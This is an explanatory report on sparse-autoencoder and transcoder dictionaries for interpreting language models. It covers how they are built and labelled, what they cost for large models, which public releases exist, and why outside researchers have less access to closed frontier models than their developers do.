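# Who can look inside frontier AI models: unequal access to interpretability between developers and outside researchers

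## What is a dictionary of model features, and what must someone have to build one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists mostly of learned numbers, called weights, which stay the same from one use to the next. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers then computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations change with every text, and they must contain whatever information the model computes about a passage while predicting the next word.

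Interpretability research tries to determine what the activations represent. Since 2023, one of its main tools has been the dictionary, a trained set of directions into which researchers break activations down. Each direction usually has a short text label. A researcher with a dictionary can run a text through the model and list the concepts that seem to be active, which the model's output may not reveal.

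Building a dictionary requires the model's activations, which only someone running the model from its weights can supply. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. The developers of the most capable models mostly keep their weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API) that returns text. These developers can therefore build dictionaries for their strongest models, while most outsiders build them for smaller, open-weight ones.

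### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A neuron is one entry in the list of numbers inside a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of the layer that processes each token by itself). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A reader learns very little from knowing that such a neuron is active, which is why researchers at the AI company Anthropic moved away from neurons, the obvious unit to study.

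The proposed explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. These combinations seldom interfere with each other because most concepts are absent from most texts, so few combinations are in use at once. If this is right, researchers should look for concepts as directions in the space of activations, and there should be more of these directions than neurons.

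The Anthropic group also tried to train models that would be readable from the start. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, neurons still mixed concepts, because a model predicts text better by representing two concepts ambiguously than by representing one well and ignoring the other. So they decomposed the activations of a finished model, which anyone who has the weights can do without having taken part in the training.

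### How a sparse autoencoder works

The instrument they chose was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, set out the version that Google trained for its open-weight Gemma 3 models. Let x be an activation vector of n numbers. An encoder turns x into a longer list f(x) of M numbers, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

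f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. Each of the M entries of f(x) is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the latent contributes when active. M is much larger than n. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. The function σ sets most entries to zero. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Another design, TopK, keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero.

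Training looks for the matrices, vectors and thresholds that make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of nonzero latents multiplied by λ, the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, the network could use hundreds of latents for every token, and they would be no easier to interpret than neurons.

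A toy example shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Activations have two numbers, and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). There are no biases, and the encoder measures how far x points along each direction. For x = (3, 4.5) it computes 3, 4.5 and 5.4. If every threshold is 5, only the third latent is active, and the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. With thresholds of 2, 2 and 6, the first two latents would be active and would reconstruct x exactly, but the loss would be slightly higher, at 0.20. If λ were halved, the two-latent dictionary would have the lower loss, at 0.10 against 0.14. The people who train a dictionary choose λ, and that choice partly determines which latents others see.

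The loss used to train a dictionary does not measure meaning. McDougall and colleagues call the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from features, the concepts that the model is thought to represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without recovering the structure that the model uses. It may split one concept over several latents. A specialised latent may also absorb part of a broader concept, so that the broad latent stays inactive on cases it should cover. An inactive latent therefore does not prove that the concept is absent.

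### Transcoders, and a case for going back to neurons

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder's latents therefore describe steps in a computation. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits, the chains of units through which a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

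Recent work has made the need for trained dictionaries less clear, at least for circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. A circuit of about 200 raw neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely. It was about as small as one built from SAE latents, but didn't require training a dictionary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents were close copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these copies typically accounted for around half or more of all latent activity.

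The older complaint about neurons is still partly true. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder latent's, but its weaker ones mix several concepts. Neurons are also poor at picking out very specific things. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder latent responded to the phrase in about three quarters of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Using neurons would save outside researchers the cost of training a dictionary, but they would still need the same access to the model.

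### How latents get their labels

A freshly trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unnamed directions, or latents. There are often tens of thousands and sometimes millions, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers have language models name them. The method dates to OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored labels for all 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to SAEs with a three-step procedure, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and published their code.

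1. **Collect.** They run the model over a large body of text, 10 million tokens in this case, and record where each latent is active and how strongly.
2. **Label.** For each latent they pick 40 short passages that activate it, mark the active tokens, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. One latent was active on "return", on "circle back" and on "forced to retreat". The label described words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.
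3. **Score.** A language model receives the label and a fresh mix of passages, some of which activate the latent and some of which do not, and has to tell them apart. With the label above, "We needed to go back" should count as a hit and a mention of a baritone should not.

The simplest way to label a latent is to show the model only the passages that activate it most. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces specific labels that fit the strongest cases but miss many weaker ones, while showing passages from the whole range of activation strengths can produce labels too vague to be useful.

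There are also several ways to score a label. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks fit the label. In simulation, OpenAI's original test, it predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. Simulation is the most demanding of these methods, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes it as needing a lot of computation and fairly large models.

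Researchers disagree about how much a good score proves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that language models now both write the labels and grade them, with no correct answer to check either against. When a score is low, it is hard to tell whether the label is bad or the latent has no single coherent meaning. Scores also miss some faults. For example, two latents might split mathematical vocabulary between them arbitrarily, yet each would look coherent by itself.

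*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports a flaw in test data from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries and their labels. In passages stored for one GPT-2 dictionary, the strongest activation nearly always falls on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on active and inactive passages) of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and found no sign that the language models used this shortcut in the few cases that could have shown it. The labels may well be accurate, but a high score on such data is poor evidence that they are.

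*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels more carefully. It uses one set of articles to write labels and a separate set to score them. It includes difficult negatives, which are passages that activate a similar latent but not the one being tested, and it has two language models from different companies grade each other's labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues would consider this fairly strong support for a label, and would consider the support weak if it came only from hand-picked examples. All of these tests compare predictions with the latent's true activations, so checking a label requires the same access as writing it.

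### What a builder needs

The procedure has a few requirements. Anyone with enough money can meet some of them, but for a closed-weight model only the developer can meet the others.

| Requirement | Open-weight model | Closed-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, or a feed of activations | Free to download; remote services also exist | Only the developer can grant this |
| Suitable text | Public collections, which may differ from the model's own training text | Public collections; only the developer can share its training text |
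| Computing power and storage | Money buys this | Money buys this, but it is no use without activations |
| A labelling model | Money buys this | Money buys this |
| Permission to study and publish | Usually comes with the licence | Only the developer can grant this |

Building a dictionary does not always require having the model's weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared service that runs large open-weight models and lets researchers work with their internals remotely. A developer of a closed model could in principle offer the same kind of access. Engineering and money can overcome the obstacle of model size. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *interpretability infra at frontier scale* that it collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

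The choice of text affects the result. When Paulo and colleagues ran one large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B over a public web collection, 15% of the latents never became active, so they could not be labeled. On a collection closer to the dictionary's training data, the figure fell to 1%. McDougall and colleagues, at Google, could train on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training data, which outsiders have to approximate.

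Outside researchers can pay to use a closed model to label the features of an open one. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's default labels come from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the site also offers labels by GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But researchers cannot buy access to the internals of these closed models in the same way.

Permission is the least technical requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who give outsiders non-public access typically use individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what is published, so someone who gets the activations may still not be free to publish the dictionary.

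### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers use three terms for these degrees of openness. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some signals, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access includes the full activations, the weights and the architecture.

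*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) uses these terms to define three access levels. The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to work.

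- **Access Level 1** is black-box access with minimal information, for at least 20 business days. Evaluators can query the model before its release, including versions without safety training.
- **Access Level 2** is grey-box access with more information, again for at least 20 business days. It adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data.
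- **Access Level 3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, for more than 20 business days. It adds full activations and gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an internal number changed.

Whether an evaluator can build a dictionary depends on where the proposal draws the line between its second and third levels, and it is slightly inconsistent about this. Its general overview includes "inner neuron activations" in grey-box access, but its specification of Access Level 2 omits them. An evaluator with only the access listed in that specification would have no activations to train a dictionary on.

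Developers can grant Level 3 access without handing over the weights. Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders study its internals through a controlled interface or at the developer's offices. A feed of activations is enough to train an SAE and label its latents. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model, but their paper relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

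## What does it cost to build and label a dictionary for a very large model?

The costs of building and labeling a dictionary come from running the model to collect its activations, storing them, training the dictionary, and having another model label the latents. For an open-weight model, anyone can estimate these costs from published figures and current prices.

### One layer of a trillion-parameter model

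Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives enough detail to price the first step for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters (another word for weights). Goodfire collected activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. After compression they filled about 33 terabytes (TB) of disk. Each node, a server with eight GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), processed 14,000 tokens a second. The computing time follows from these numbers:

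3,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 14,000 tokens per second ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 60 hours on one node

60 hours × 8 GPUs = 480 GPU-hours

Goodfire finished overnight by running ten nodes in parallel for about six hours. A group with a single node would wait two and a half days but pay for the same 480 GPU-hours.

Goodfire doesn't say which GPUs it used, so the price depends on guessing which ones. The table uses rental prices for 28 November 2026 from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

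| Nvidia GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Price of 480 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | about $1,400 |
| H200 | $6.88 | about $3,300 |
| B200 | $9.52 | about $4,600 |
| B300 | $10.85 | about $5,200 |

The H200 is a reasonable guess because eight of them together have about 1.1 TB of memory, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each. The newer B200 and B300 would probably finish in fewer hours, so the last two rows are likely too high.

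Rental prices also vary a lot between sellers. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists one version of the H200 at $3.62 an hour on one marketplace in early October, which would lower the bill to about $1,700. Even for one type of GPU, advertised prices can differ from what renters pay. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The estimate therefore can't be much more precise than "a few thousand dollars".

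The low price depends on efficient software. At 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a naive speed, the job would take 347 days. On Goodfire's hardware, a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week. If it used all ten nodes for that week, it would have taken about 13,400 GPU-hours, which would cost $92,000 at the H200 price.

Much of the saving comes from having the model read existing text instead of generating new text, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text together but has to generate new ones one at a time. Goodfire therefore adapted SGLang, an open-source program for running large models quickly, to record activations while the model read. A separate process copied the activations to disk so that writing them didn't hold up the model.

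### What the $3,300 leaves out

The estimate covers one successful collection run and leaves out failed runs, storage and the salaries of the engineers who adapted SGLang. Goodfire also describes collecting activations from texts that a model wrote in advance. The six hours don't include the computing time needed to write those texts.

Three billion tokens may also be too few for a thorough dictionary, and Goodfire calls its run an initial pass. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used between 4 and 16 billion tokens to train each dictionary for the much smaller Gemma 2 models. At Goodfire's speed, 16 billion tokens would take about 2,500 GPU-hours and cost around $17,500 on H200s.

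The next step is to train the dictionary. Using eight of Google's TPU v3 AI chips, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary with 131,000 latents. They trained dictionaries of this size on 8 billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches. At that speed, a training run takes roughly 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours, on a type of chip that was already old in 2024.

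One training run is therefore fairly cheap, but builders usually train several versions with different penalties on active latents, because they don't know in advance which penalty will give the most useful dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 dictionaries for only about 400 combinations of model, location and dictionary size. Training also requires fast storage. To train a single dictionary for Gemma 2 9B at full speed, they had to read more than a gigabyte of activations from disk every second.

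### From one layer to every layer

A dictionary for one layer misses whatever the model represents only in other layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls the computation that SAEs require a major barrier to their wider use, mainly because researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and often for several places within a layer.

For Kimi K2 Thinking, storage would grow in proportion to the number of layers. If a model has 60 layers and each needs 33 TB, the total is about 2 petabytes. If rented storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, one layer costs about $660 a month and 60 layers cost about $40,000 a month.

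Collecting data from sixty layers instead of one need not take sixty times as many GPU-hours, because the model computes every layer each time it processes a text. Moving the data is harder. One layer produces about 11 kilobytes per token after compression, or 154 megabytes a second on each node. Sixty layers would produce more than 9 gigabytes a second on each node, which would slow collection if the disks could not keep up.

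The storage needed depends on the length of the activation vectors and the precision of the numbers, and only indirectly on the size of the model. Lieberum and colleagues at Google stored activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B as uncompressed 32-bit numbers, and needed about 100 tebibytes (110 TB) for 8 billion tokens. That is about 14 kilobytes per token, more than Goodfire needed per token for a model roughly a hundred times larger.

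A model's dictionaries can also have more parameters than the model itself. Alibaba's Qwen Team has published dictionaries for several of its Qwen models. According to the team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), each layer of Qwen3.5-27B has activation vectors of 5,120 numbers and a dictionary of 81,920 latents. The encoder and decoder matrices each contain 5,120 × 81,920 numbers, so one dictionary has about 840 million parameters. The dictionaries for all 64 layers have about 54 billion, twice as many as the model. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) cites this kind of growth as an open problem and proposes a decomposition method meant to scale better.

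### What Google spent on full suites

Gemma Scope, the first of Google's two public dictionary suites, covered every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), reports that this took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding one part of that model's training. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations.

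Lieberum and colleagues also report that their project used over 20% of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a fifth of that is about 6.3 × 10²². An H100 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed, would need around 44,000 hours. At $2.95 an hour, that would cost roughly $130,000. Repeating the project would cost more, because real jobs often run less efficiently and this estimate excludes failed runs.

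Storage could cost more than the computing. At the assumed $20 per terabyte per month, 22.5 PB costs $450,000 a month. But Lieberum and colleagues concluded that, on their own infrastructure, storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. A company with its own data centers may pay far less for storage than a customer who rents it.

An outside group could instead generate activations during training and discard them afterwards. Lieberum and colleagues say this makes sense when disk space is limited or when the builders already know which settings they want. But to try another penalty later, they would have to run the model again.

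Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, used about five times as much storage. According to Google DeepMind's announcement (December 2025), the team stored about 110 PB of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters. Together, the dictionaries have about as many parameters as Kimi K2 Thinking, although the largest Gemma 3 model has only 27 billion. Renting 110 PB of storage at the price assumed above would cost $2.2 million a month.

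### Why dictionaries that span layers cost more

Dictionaries that cover several layers at once account for some of the extra cost. A model may spread one concept over many layers, and separate dictionaries for each layer would represent it with several near-duplicate latents. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a latent read from one layer and contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

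Each latent then needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it can affect. In a model with 10 layers, latents in the first layer need 10 directions each, those in the second need 9, and so on down to 1. This gives 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 pairs of layers, each with its own block of decoder weights. A model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the layers makes the decoder almost four times as large (20 layers have 210 pairs). With a separate dictionary for each layer, doubling the layers would only double the total size.

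McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by using sparse kernels, which are GPU routines designed for data that is mostly zeros. An ordinary matrix multiplication processes every latent, but a sparse kernel can skip the inactive ones, which contribute zero. In one of the Gemma 3 cross-layer transcoders, about 150 of roughly 512,000 latents are active at a time, so the decoder needs to process fewer than one in 3,000.

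If the number of active latents stays fixed, adding a layer gives each of them at most one more output to compute, so the work grows roughly with the number of layers instead of its square. But the kernels don't make the dictionary smaller, and the weights for every pair of layers still have to be in memory. McDougall and colleagues split these weights across many chips and shortened the training by starting from dictionaries they had already trained on single layers. Even so, they trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

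### What labels cost

A simple formula gives the cost of labelling:

cost = number of latents × (tokens per label + tokens per score) × price per token

The tokens are those that the labelling model reads and writes. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers with 81,920 latents each, or about 5.2 million in total. The Qwen Team released two versions of each dictionary with different numbers of active latents, so labelling both would double every figure below.

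Paulo and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, published costs for their procedure. Writing labels with the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200 per million latents. Scoring costs far more because they tested each label on 100 passages. Fuzzing, which tests whether the right tokens are marked, took about 19,800 tokens per latent and cost $676 per 100,000 latents. Detection, which tests whether a whole passage activates the latent, took about 17,200 tokens per latent and cost $588 per 100,000.

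The scoring costs are consistent, since both work out at $0.34 per million tokens. The labelling cost looks too low. For each label, the model reads 40 passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens, which at that rate comes to $435 per million latents. If the instructions and the written label bring the total to 2,000 tokens, the cost would be about $680 per million latents, over three times the published figure. The difference has little effect on the total cost because labelling is such a small part of it.

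Token prices have changed since then. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, estimates that running open-weight models on fully utilized rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. Almost all the tokens used in labelling and scoring are input, which is usually cheaper to process than output, so applying Ornn's range to every token probably overstates the cost.

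| Step for all of Qwen3.5-27B | Tokens | At Paulo and colleagues' token price | At Ornn's 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10 billion | $3,600 | $1,300–3,700 |
| Fuzzing scores | 104 billion | $35,400 | $12,500–36,400 |
| Detection scores | 90 billion | $30,800 | $10,800–31,600 |
| Total | 205 billion | about $70,000 | about $25,000–72,000 |

The choice of labelling model can affect the cost more than the change in prices does. Paulo and colleagues' figures imply that both kinds of score would cost about $610,000 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that Claude and Llama gave similar distributions of fuzzing and detection scores, which is a good reason to use the cheaper model.

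A smaller project paid prices closer to Claude's. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same procedure to label 540 latents for about $50, including $45 for scoring. At that rate, about nine cents per latent, labeling all the latents for Qwen3.5-27B would cost about $485,000.

A group could spend less by using fewer passages to score each latent's label. Scoring cost is proportional to the number of passages, so 20 per latent would cost a fifth as much as 100. The group could also label every latent and score only a random sample, which would be enough to estimate the overall quality of the labels but would leave most of them untested.

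Paulo and colleagues also tried a scoring method that uses a small text-matching model and costs $50 per 100,000 latents, or about $2,600 for Qwen3.5-27B. But its scores correlated less with human ratings (0.32) than those from fuzzing (0.69) or detection (0.59).

Latents can even be labelled without a labelling model. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five tokens that activate it most strongly. Running 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text through GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, produced labels for 99% of 131,072 latents. Five tokens may be enough to describe a latent that responds to a particular word, but they reveal little about one that responds to the meaning of a whole passage.

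### Who can afford what

Computing costs are hardly a barrier for small models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) estimates that its experiments on Gemma 2 2B, including training the SAEs, would take about 30 hours on an A6000, a workstation GPU. Mills lists the L40S, a newer card, at $0.97 an hour, so 30 hours would cost less than $30.

The table below compares this with the larger projects. The last column is a rough judgement, because budgets vary and the prices exclude salaries.

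| Task | Approximate cost | Who could pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| SAE experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model | Under $30 | Almost any university group |
| Labels and scores for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B | $400–1,100 | Most university groups |
| Activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking | $3,300 | A university group with a modest grant |
| Labels and scores for every layer of Qwen3.5-27B | $25,000–72,000 | A funded start-up, or a university group with a large grant |
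| Computing for a suite like Gemma Scope | $130,000 or more, before storage | A well-funded start-up or a developer |
| A suite like Gemma Scope 2 | 110 PB of storage, plus computing | In practice, a large developer |

A university group may have more trouble with the engineering than with the cost. Goodfire's run was cheap because its staff knew how to modify the software that serves a trillion-parameter model. A group without those skills could pay many times more for the same activations. Once someone publishes a dictionary, others can use it without paying to build it again, and Google gave this as its reason for releasing its suites.

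These prices don't apply to an outsider who wants to study a closed-weight model, because the developer doesn't sell the model's activations. The developer can collect them itself and usually already owns the hardware. For a closed model about the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, collecting activations from one layer would probably cost the developer a few thousand dollars.

Closed models can make it more expensive to study open ones. For example, the scoring method called simulation predicts a latent's strength at every token. A cheaper version gets all the predictions for a passage in one step, but it needs the probabilities that the scoring model assigns to the tokens in its prompt. Paulo and colleagues note that the providers of the best closed models don't supply these, so a researcher has to request the predictions one token at a time. They estimate that for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raises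 the cost of scoring 100,000 latents from $31,500 to $219,100.

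## Which dictionaries can outsiders use, and what do hosting platforms let them do?

Outsiders can avoid most of these costs by downloading a dictionary someone else has trained. To use it on new text, they still have to run the model it belongs to, which is easy for a small model but hard for a very large one. Two free services help with this. Neuronpedia lets people browse and test published dictionaries, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs researchers' own experiments.

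### The main public releases

The table lists the main public dictionaries for language models. It draws on the makers' descriptions and on Neuronpedia's release pages and newsletters, including *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). A dash marks a detail to check on the download page.

| Release | Maker | Models | Layers | Latents per dictionary | Licence | Labels |
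|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All for 2B and 9B, a few for 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | CC-BY-4.0 | For many, on Neuronpedia |
| Llama Scope (2024) | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 33,000 or 131,000 | Apache 2.0 for its transcoders | On Neuronpedia |
| Llama SAEs (January 2025) | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 19 (8B), layer 50 (70B) | About 65,000 for 70B | Llama 3.3 licence for 70B | On Neuronpedia for 70B |
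| Llama Scope R1 (February 2025) | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Layer 15 on Neuronpedia | 33,000 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 SAEs (April 2025) | Goodfire | DeepSeek R1 (671B) | Layer 37 | At least 24,000 | – | A few, plus top examples for every latent |
| gpt-oss SAEs (2025) | Andy Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | – | – | – | On Neuronpedia |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All | 16,000 to 1 million | CC-BY-4.0 | For many, on Neuronpedia |
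| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 33,000 to 131,000 | – | For one layer of three models, on Neuronpedia |
| Olmo 3 SAEs (May 2026) | David Chanin (7B), Bartosz Cywiński (32B) | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | Layer 16 (7B), layer 32 (32B) | 65,000 (7B), 131,000 (32B) | – | On Neuronpedia |
| Gemma 4 SAEs (June 2026) | David Chanin | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B | One per model | 65,000, or 131,000 for 31B | – | On Neuronpedia |

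The Llama Scope R1 dictionaries are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, as Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* page shows. The name is misleading because DeepSeek only trained that model to imitate R1, which is more than 80 times larger.

Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* dictionary has a width of roughly 65,000 latents, estimated by dividing its file size by the size of each latent. The file is 4.3 GB of 32-bit numbers. Llama 3.3 70B has activation vectors of 8,192 numbers, so each latent needs 8,192 encoder weights and 8,192 decoder weights at 4 bytes each, or about 66 kilobytes.

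A dictionary can have a different licence from the model it describes, and people who can download a dictionary aren't always free to build on it. Shabalin and Piotrowski list Gemma Scope 2 under CC-BY-4.0, which allows any reuse with credit, while the Gemma 3 models have Google's own terms of use. They used another set of dictionaries, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with the author's permission.

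### What the two largest suites contain

Gemma Scope 2 is the most complete of these releases. For every layer, it has SAEs for three places: the output of the attention mechanism (which moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP, and the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to and passes on. It also has two designs of transcoder, with and without a direct linear path from input to output. Each comes in two widths and two levels of sparsity:

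3 places × 2 widths × 2 sparsity levels = 12 SAEs

2 designs × 2 widths × 2 sparsity levels = 8 transcoders

This makes 20 dictionaries per layer. McDougall and colleagues also adapted every dictionary to the chat version of its model, using the Gemma models' own replies. At four depths in each model, they trained dictionaries of additional widths and a few that differ only in their random starting values. Users can compare those few to see whether a latent recurs or depends on chance.

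Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most people looking for latents connected with some behaviour start with the residual stream at one of the four depths, using a dictionary with 262,000 latents of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. Tracing a circuit requires transcoders for all layers. The computation needed grows quickly with the number of latents, so transcoders with 16,000 latents each may be the better choice, especially for the larger models.

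Qwen-Scope covers slightly larger models in less detail. It has two dictionaries for each of the 272 layers in its seven models, or 544 in total. All the dictionaries read the residual stream, so the suite has no transcoders. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. According to *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's team trained the dictionaries on in-house pretraining data, so outsiders can use them but can't repeat the training exactly.

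In one example, the team used a dictionary to correct a Qwen3 model that slipped into Chinese partway through answering an English prompt. They ranked the dictionary's latents by their activity on the faulty answer and found one for the Chinese language near the top. When they suppressed it, the model answered in English. Another user with the same dictionary and model could repeat this experiment.

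### How far these dictionaries are from the frontier

Developers seldom publish the sizes of closed models, so the largest open-weight models are the best available comparison. The hosting company Phala lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters (*DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). That is 2.4 times the size of DeepSeek R1, the largest model with a public dictionary, and about 46 times the size of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the largest model in the table with a dictionary for every layer.

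Comparing total sizes somewhat overstates the second gap, because both models are mixtures of experts and use only some of their parameters for each token. V4 Pro uses 49 billion per token and the Qwen model about 3 billion, a ratio of about 16.

Size is only one of the ways in which public dictionaries fall short. The table below adds coverage and age.

| Model with public dictionaries | Parameters | Layers covered | Model released |
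|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1 of 61 | January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 1 of 80 | December 2024 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 40 of 40 | 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 1 | 2026 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 62 of 62 | March 2025 |

For a very large model, outsiders can only get a dictionary that covers a single layer, and the model is almost two years old. With only one layer, a researcher can't trace how the model arrived at a concept or what the model did with that concept next. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of recent models, but only models with up to 35 billion parameters.

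Most dictionaries are for smaller models, but larger and newer models may work differently. When Goodfire tried to steer R1 by strengthening individual latents, it found two effects that it hadn't seen in models without long written reasoning. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering failed from the first token of R1's reasoning and worked only after an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Strengthening some latents further also made the model return to its normal behaviour before its output became incoherent. Someone who had practised only on small chat models would not have expected either effect, though Goodfire had not studied them systematically.

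Goodfire trained a larger dictionary, an SAE on one layer of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, but outsiders can't download it. Goodfire used it to steer the model's reasoning while the model was writing, and offered readers a demonstration at South Park Commons. In September 2026, Goodfire had six public models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, none of them for Kimi K2. The newest dated from August 2025, before Goodfire's work on Kimi. Kimi K2 Thinking's own weights are public, so the missing access is due to Goodfire not releasing the dictionary.

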